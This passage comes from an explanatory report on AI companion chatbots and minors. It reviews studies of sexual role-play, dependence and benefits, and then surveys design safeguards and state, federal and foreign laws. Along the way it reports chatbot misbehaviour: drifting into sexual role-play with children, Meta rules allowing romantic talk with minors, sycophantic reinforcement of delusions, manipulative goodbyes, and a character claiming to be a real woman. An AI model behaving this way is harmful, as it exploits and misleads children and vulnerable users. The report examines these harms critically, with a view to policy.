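About one in six young users took part in sexual role-play, but those who did returned to it more often than users returned to any other theme in the table. A small number of very heavy users probably raised this average. Young people typed the most on days that involved violence, followed by days that involved sexual role-play. Seeking emotional support was less common than public concern might suggest, although teenagers may also work through distress in a story without asking for help.

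Younger users were more likely to engage in role-play. Sexual role-play appeared on 11% to 19% of app-days among children under 12, while the figures for sexual and romantic role-play among 16- and 17-year-olds were 2% to 8%. Older teenagers used chatbots much more for schoolwork and similar tasks, which reduces the share of other uses.

The age pattern may also reflect which families use monitoring software. Parents might install it for a ten-year-old only if they are already worried about him, but more routinely for a teenager. Some recorded ages are clearly wrong, since the data include eight "one-year-olds", and an older brother or a parent may have used some of the devices. Maheux and colleagues think the true rates could be higher in families that do not monitor their children, but the results could equally overstate the risk if parents are more likely to monitor children who take more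 risks. Several of the researchers work for Aura, which sells parental monitoring.

### Sexual role-play with minors

The study recorded only what the children typed, so it can't establish who started the sexual conversations. In some cases it may have been the chatbot. Young users in a later study of Reddit posts described unwanted "role drift", in which a character they had chosen for another purpose turned romantic or sexual. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that testers could easily get companions to engage in sexual role-play, even on Character.AI with its teen protections switched on.

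Curiosity about sex is a normal part of adolescence, and a private conversation with software carries no risk of pregnancy or of a classmate repeating it. The developmental concern is what the conversation teaches. With another person, a teenager has to notice hesitation, accept a refusal and be able to refuse. A character that agrees to everything gives no practice in accepting a refusal, and one that continues after the user objects may teach her that objecting is useless. Maheux and colleagues also found that violence and sexual role-play often occurred on the same day, and that the role-play itself was violent in many cases. Whether these conversations change how young people treat partners is unknown.

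In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document whose rules allowed the company's chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though they ruled out some more explicit content. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about these passages, the company removed them and said they were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies.

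Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines, so this case differs from one in which a model produces a reply nobody foresaw. The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations with children. It also doesn't show that anyone at Meta wanted these conversations, because the guidelines described what staff should treat as acceptable, not what they should aim for.

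A chatbot that refused to discuss sex at all would fail some young people. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that many young people turn to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones. Some of the messages Maheux and colleagues coded as sexual content were questions about sexual health. A 13-year-old who asks what to do about a stranger demanding photographs needs a clear answer and encouragement to tell an adult she trusts. A company can allow that conversation without allowing its characters to flirt with her.

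### Teenagers who say they cannot stop

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines how young people describe relying too much on AI companions. The researchers collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, narrowed them to 3,930 that seemed relevant to teenagers, and took 17,053 quotations from those. They used a computer program to group similar quotations, then interpreted the groups.

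The posts described comfort, recognition and a chance to explore identities or rehearse relationships. They also described dependence, time lost from schoolwork, and companions taking the place of other people. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. Children therefore remain at risk of becoming attached to a machine after they stop believing it is alive.

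The paper's title refers to the three features that the researchers think make this attachment possible. A companion replies to what the user has just written (a responsive present), appears to remember earlier conversations (a shared past) and has a recognisable personality (a social other). None of these features requires the software to have feelings. Companions combine all three, unlike a diary, which provides a shared past but never answers, or a character in a novel, who has a personality but doesn't know the reader.

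The study can't show how common dependence is, because the researchers searched for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, and had a language model pick out quotations with instructions to prioritize dependence. They also inferred the writers' ages. In a check on 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model classified as teenage matched the comparison label, but it missed 26% of the posts that should have qualified. Some of the writers were probably adults who mentioned their parents or exams.

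An earlier study by some of the same researchers had firmer evidence of users' ages, because it examined 318 posts on a Character.AI forum by users who said they were between 13 and 17. Many had started using the app for support or creative play. Their accounts matched several signs of behavioural addiction, such as needing more time with the chatbot, feeling distress without it and returning after trying to quit. They reported losing sleep, doing worse at school and having strained relationships. Some stopped using it when they recognised the harm or became more involved in life offline, and others stopped when changes to the app put them off.

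These teenagers had chosen to post about a problem, and nobody checked their ages or grades. Their posts are good evidence that some teenagers feel unable to stop using a companion, but weak evidence that the companion caused everything that went wrong at the same time. They also describe the experience in more detail than a questionnaire could.

Questionnaires on chatbot dependence may miss some people who struggle with their use. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 considered themselves dependent, yet they did not score as dependent on existing scales. By "dependent" they mostly meant that they used chatbots constantly and handed over tasks they could once do themselves, whereas many scales borrow their questions from addiction research. Such scales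 could therefore miss a loss of confidence or ability in teenagers, which may matter more for their development than withdrawal symptoms.

It is also uncertain whether dependence causes distress or distress causes dependence. In the study that surveyed adolescents twice, distress came before dependence, not after it. Nagata and colleagues add that wanting to escape from feelings and wanting social connection helped to explain the link. Taking the app away from a distressed teenager would leave both needs unmet.

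### What young people gain

In the survey reported by HealthDay, 92% of young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful. Professional care is often unavailable. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, the paper behind that report, notes that four in ten American teenagers with a recent episode of major depression say they received no mental health services.

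These ratings measure whether young people liked the advice, and people tend to like sycophantic replies. The survey also found that 63% of those who asked for such advice had told nobody. Privacy may have allowed them to ask, but it also means that no adult is in a position to notice bad advice or a worsening illness.

Practising social skills is the most promising benefit for development. A shy boy who wants to join a conversation at lunch can try out an opening line with a companion several times without anyone laughing at him. Among the users surveyed by Robb and Mann, 18% had used conversation starters in real life after practising them with a companion. The figure was 13% for expressing emotions, 11% for apologising or resolving conflicts, and 11% for standing up for themselves. Girls were more likely than boys to have used at least one such skill (45% compared with 34%).

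The survey did not measure whether these teenagers got better at the skills, and 60% of users did not practise social skills with companions. Practice may also teach the wrong lesson if the companion responds favourably to everything. To prepare someone to apologise to a person, it would sometimes have to act as if it were still angry, misunderstand or change the subject. A companion tuned to please is badly suited to this, though a developer could design one to respond more realistically and to encourage the user to try the conversation with a person.

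Isolated teenagers could gain the most from AI companions. A gay teenager in a hostile town, or a teenager whose disability keeps her at home, may have nobody else to talk to about who she is. These teenagers may also be the most likely to rely too heavily on a companion. No trial has shown which effect is larger for them.

### Age, maturity and the missing long-term studies

In a 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents, the American Psychological Association pointed out that age is not a reliable marker of maturity or psychological competence. A 15-year-old with close friends and a hobby may lose interest in a companion after a week, while a lonely 19-year-old may organise his life around one. A ban for minors would not have applied to Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19 when he took a crossbow to Windsor Castle.

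Age groups still differ on average. The younger teenagers surveyed by Robb and Mann were more trusting than the older ones, and children understand machines differently at 5 and at 15. A company that knows only a user's age can reasonably set more cautious defaults for a 13-year-old. But users may still need protection after they turn 18, and the risk varies among 17-year-olds.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of long-term studies. Companions based on modern language models have been popular only since about 2022, so someone who began using one at 13 is still a teenager. Nagata and colleagues found that most studies of adolescents and generative AI questioned participants only once. To learn whether companions affect how people handle conflict or intimacy as adults, researchers would have to follow children for many years, and by then the products would be very different.

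Shorter studies could still test parts of the mechanism. Researchers could hardly assign 13-year-olds to an intimate companion, but they could ask existing users to take a month's break, choosing at random who goes first. After the first group's break, they could compare how the two groups handle a staged disagreement with another teenager. Character.AI's decision to bar minors from open-ended chats in November 2025 offered another opportunity. If researchers have measurements from before that date, they can compare later changes in heavy users with those in similar teenagers who had never used the app. They would also need to check whether the heavy users had moved to a different chatbot.

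## Design changes and laws meant to reduce the risks

Companies and lawmakers have acted without waiting for long-term studies. The safeguards with the best evidence are changes to what the chatbot says, because researchers can test these changes by giving different versions to similar people and comparing the results.

### Changing the chatbot's replies

Making chatbots less sycophantic by default could reduce bad advice, reinforcement of delusions and users' dissatisfaction with their friends. Companies might do this by training models on examples of kind disagreement, or by giving less weight to users' approval. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a neutral chatbot ended up more satisfied with their social lives than people who used a sycophantic one. GPT-5.4 also endorsed delusions much less often than GPT-4o in response to the same messages, though this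 doesn't show which change in training helped.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, so a company that limits sycophancy on its own could lose users to a rival. A law would apply to both companies. JCOTS suggests requiring a default with limited sycophancy and letting users switch to other versions if they create an account. Adults could still choose, and people who never change their settings would have some protection.

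Such a rule is hard to write well. Adam's Law, which California enacted in September 2026, requires companies to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery" of children, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). But tests by Nicholls and colleagues showed that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion without complimenting the user, so a company could remove the compliments and leave the more dangerous agreement with delusions in place.

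Limits on chatbots' claims to have feelings are meant to reduce users' attachment, guilt and belief that the chatbot is conscious. For users under 18, Google has safeguards that stop its chatbot from simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion. The evidence for such limits is indirect. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warmer models were sadder at parting but no worse off in overall health, and "warmth" included humour and self-disclosure as well as displays of emotion. No trial appears to have tested claims to have feelings separately from these other traits. Users probably lose little from the limits, since a chatbot can tell someone that her day sounds painful without claiming to be in pain itself.

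An easy exit means the companion accepts a goodbye and stops. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral reply did. Nobody has tested whether easier exits improve sleep or reduce dependence over months. JCOTS recommends this rule for users of all ages and would extend it to deleting an account. Adam's Law protects only children and targets replies that discourage breaks or present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going.

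### Break reminders and time limits

California's first companion law, SB 243, requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors, as TechInformed reports. The adults in *Self-Expansion Through AI* used AI socially for about five and a half hours a week, or 47 minutes a day, so an average user would not talk long enough to see the reminder, and anyone who did see it could dismiss it.

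Under Adam's Law, the default limits for children are stricter, at one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. A teenager who reaches the limit could still move to another company's app.

It is also unclear how much a time limit would help. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes in the 981-person trial is only a correlation. In the French trial by Fréget and colleagues, asking people to have at least one personal conversation a day increased loneliness, and a two-hour limit would still allow such conversations. Time limits may do more to protect sleep and prevent the very long conversations in which some models become less safe.

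### Whether a "not human" notice can hurt

Notices that a chatbot is not human are meant to prevent deception. They might help someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet a chatbot character that had told him it was a real woman. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) argues that chatbots should regularly tell users, "I'm not human."

Most users already know that a chatbot isn't a person, but many become attached anyway. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may even do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage them to reveal more. A reminder could also be painful for someone who has nobody else to talk to and is told that the only listener who seems to care does not exist, and it might arrive while they are describing suicidal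 thoughts.

This argument rests mostly on what users say about their relationships with chatbots, because no trial appears to have measured how repeated reminders affect lonely people. Saying nothing is also risky, since a user who comes to believe a character loves them may suffer more when the company changes the character. JCOTS recommends a label that stays on the screen, which would inform people without interrupting them. But few of the apps that Brigham and colleagues audited had one. The chatbot should also answer truthfully whenever someone asks what it is.

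### Parental controls

OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their children's and says automated systems scan for severe distress. Google allows children under 13 to use its chatbot only through a family account, where a parent can switch it off. Meta has announced settings that let parents block AI characters and see the topics their teenagers discuss with them, and Snap lets parents disable its chatbot.

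These controls target several harms, but they depend on parents finding and managing them across many products. People JCOTS interviewed said some features did not work well for parents, and companies publish little about how well their safeguards work. Common Sense Media rates Character.AI and all four companies' chatbots as "high" or "unacceptable" risk. Many children say no parent has talked to them about AI safety, so controls that parents must switch on would probably miss many families.

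Adam's Law makes the strict settings the default. Only a parent can relax the time limits, allow push notifications or, for younger children, turn on memory of earlier conversations. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. For users aged 16 and 17, a company can provide memory by default only if it has effective safeguards against the chatbot becoming less safe as the history grows. The evidence on memory is mixed, since in tests with delusional users, longer histories made some models less safe and others more careful.

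### Age assurance

Rules for minors work only if the company knows which users are minors. It can ask users for their birth date, estimate their age from their behaviour, as OpenAI does, or check an identity document. A child can easily lie about a birth date, but to check documents the company has to collect much more personal information.

Age-estimation software mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. In an invented example, an app has a million users, 10% of them minors, and its software recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 10% of the adults for minors. It would flag 90,000 minors and 90,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. Half of the people flagged would be adults, who would have to accept a children's version or prove their age.

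California relies mainly on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. The signal gives the app the user's age bracket, so chatbot companies don't each have to collect identity documents. But the signal depends on the age entered when the device is set up, and a child with an old phone may enter a false one. Companies can avoid checking ages by giving every user the children's protections. New York's newest law requires companies to verify age and offer at least one method that doesn't depend solely on a government identity document (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

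### Closing open-ended chat to minors

In autumn 2025 Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended it for them in November. Their accounts now run on a separate, more cautious model with filters for sexual, violent and other mature material. Ending open-ended chat goes further than the other safeguards in tackling sexual role-play and dependence, because it removes the conversations in which both can develop.

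Young users reacted with panic and grief, and some wrote of "losing the only 'person' who listens", according to Psychiatric Times. Their reaction suggests that some depended on the app and that a sudden closure can hurt the people it is meant to protect, so a gradual one with a route to human support would be safer.

No published study appears to have followed these users, so it is unknown whether they sleep better, see friends more or have moved to another chatbot. They could easily find one, since far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Character.AI. But a closure may help some users quit, since some teenagers in an earlier study of Reddit posts had stopped using Character.AI when changes to the app put them off.

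### What California and New York require

| Law | Main requirements | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts; notices that the companion is not human | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Crisis protocol; notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a person; break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | 1 January 2026 |
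| New York, S 9051 | Age verification; ban on about a dozen "unsafe" features for under-18s | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Age assurance, risk assessments, strict defaults, limits on harmful replies and independent audits for products open to under-18s | Mainly 1 July 2027 |

New York acted first, but California's SB 243 was the first law with specific protections for young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. He vetoed a stricter bill that, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of serious harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that the bill could lead to a total ban on the chatbots for minors.

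A year later he signed 13 child-safety bills in one day, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). One of them requires social media companies to drop "addictive" features for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, passed the state's two chambers by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

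Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If children can use the product, the company must also try to prevent 14 kinds of reply, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and encouraging a child to hide their use of the companion. It may not use personal information from a child's chats to target advertising, but it may show age-appropriate advertisements based on interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. Children who suffer actual harm from a violation can sue.

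If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm and the company decides that it is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a parent with a linked account or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. Lecher reports that companies must alert parents, but the text allows either option. The company may notify the parent only if this would not put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child. The choice is valuable because most alarms can be false, and a mistaken alert could expose a teenager's secrets to an abusive parent. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

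OpenAI supported the law and, in a letter to Newsom, praised it for recognising that "AI is not social media" and for preserving teenagers' access to useful features, including responsible uses of memory. A large company that already predicts users' ages and offers parental controls may also find the law easier to follow than a small rival.

New York's second law bars companion chatbots from telling under-18s that the chatbot has human emotions or a personal relationship with them, and from asking them unprompted emotional questions. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully collected data or models trained on it. The law bans certain features rather than companions themselves, although Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) calls it a ban on companions. A companion without those features would still be much closer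 to an ordinary assistant.

Some of those features are hard to define. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), policy analyst Justine Gluck asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a clinician may want a chatbot to ask a withdrawn teenager whether she feels safe, even though that is an emotional question. Companies will need guidance on such cases.

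### Other states and Congress

From January through July 2026, legislators in 34 states introduced about 100 chatbot bills, 16 of which became law. Many follow SB 243. They typically require regular notices that the chatbot is not human, a crisis protocol and safety reports, and they forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Minors usually get extra protection from sexual content and manipulative design. Enforcement generally falls to state attorneys general, whose offices are often understaffed.

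Many of these laws exempt customer service bots, workplace tools, smart speakers and video games. Several groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators added exemptions at the industry's request. JCOTS warns that long lists of exemptions might exclude mainstream chatbots.

No federal chatbot law appears to have passed by early December 2026, though several bills had advanced.

| Federal proposal | What it would do | Last known step |
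|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors; require age verification and "not human" notices | Senate committee approved it unanimously in April |
| KIDS Act | Require notices, crisis resources and break reminders for minors | House passed it in June |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Set similar rules, fund no ban, and block state laws on the same matters | Introduced |

The House and Senate disagree on how strict to be. In August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". A draft Senate AI bill would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If a weak federal law replaced state laws, children in California and New York could have less protection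 than before.

Regulators can also use existing powers. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies in August 2025 to demand better protection for children. The same month, Texas opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI had misled people by marketing chatbots as mental health tools. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI to explain how they test companions and limit harm to young people.

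### China, the European Union and Australia

China's internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional exchange. The draft covered adults as well as children. Companies would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily and have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

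The European Union's AI Act has no special category for companions. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and it bans exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. It also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. These rules cover general chatbots, but regulators may find significant harm as hard to prove as bereaved families do. Privacy law has produced a more concrete result, a €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on Replika's developer in 2025, partly for lacking effective age checks.

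Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services to use age assurance to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. The country's online safety regulator had already demanded information from four companion companies, including Character.AI.

### Companion laws and a search engine

A law that covers only companion apps could miss Google's AI Mode, a search-engine chatbot that can also hold long personal conversations. Emma's parents allege that it had such conversations with her.

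| Definition of a covered chatbot | Would it cover AI Mode? |
|---|---|
| Marketed for emotional support or companionship | No |
| California: can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations | Arguable |
| Virginia House bill: simulates a lasting relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions and sustaining personal dialogue | Arguable |
| Virginia Senate bill: gives new replies to open-ended messages and keeps track of a conversation | Yes |

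CalMatters (2025) describes SB 243 as applying to ChatGPT, so a general-purpose product can fall within California's definition. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

A narrow law leaves ordinary tools alone. If a law covered every chatbot, someone asking a search engine about tax forms might have to prove her age or see reminders to take a break. The Virginia Senate bill limits this burden by exempting workplace tools, university research and some customer service, and by applying only to companies with at least 500,000 monthly users.

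JCOTS proposes a better solution, exempting products based on their design or proven safety instead of their stated purpose. Google's AI Mode could qualify if it stopped long sessions or kept no memory between them, or if a risk assessment showed that its safeguards worked. This would exempt a simple search tool from the strictest rules, but not one that acts like a confidant.

### Objections to regulation

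The main legal objection to these laws in the United States is that they violate free speech. A user may have a right to receive a chatbot's replies, and a rule against flattery or expressions of love restricts what those replies can contain. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors on free speech grounds, though states have more freedom to restrict minors' access to sexual material. The best reply to the objection is that many safeguards, such as time limits, limits on notifications and a working delete button, regulate a product's features rather than the ideas it expresses. Bans on simulated emotion are harder to defend this way, so New York's law may be more vulnerable than rules on notifications or session length.

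Age checks can put the privacy of adults as well as children at risk, since a stolen database could link names to intimate conversations. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans are ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents. Supporters of age checks can reply that a company doesn't need a name or an exact birth date to apply rules for children. California's age brackets, and its option of protecting every user in the same way, reduce the privacy risk considerably, but they don't stop children from entering a false age.

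Some people would lose support they value if AI companions were restricted. A ban could cut off an isolated gay teenager from the only place where he feels able to talk, and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* notes that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad. Laws can address this concern by regulating harmful features and leaving helpful ones available. Adam's Law, for example, targets replies that encourage reliance on a chatbot for emotional support but explicitly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. This approach answers the objection well for a rule against manipulative goodbyes, but much less well for a ban on companions for everyone under 18.

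Ambrose also warns against "moral panic" and a patchwork of state rules that would be hard to follow. The evidence is unsettled, and a hasty rule could do harm, as repeated "not human" reminders might. JCOTS replies that waiting is harmful too. With social media, governments waited for proof while companies held most of the data, and voluntary promises largely failed to prevent harm. Lawmakers have often acted on well-documented injuries to individuals before anyone could measure effects across a whole population.

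The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. Requiring that companions let users leave after saying goodbye takes less evidence to justify than removing a product that millions of people use. Laws can also produce the missing evidence if they require companies to report incidents and legislators to review the results, which JCOTS recommends doing after one year. Adam's Law does this only in part. It requires independent audits, but the reports that reach the attorney general are confidential, and the public will see only an annual summary, starting in 2028.
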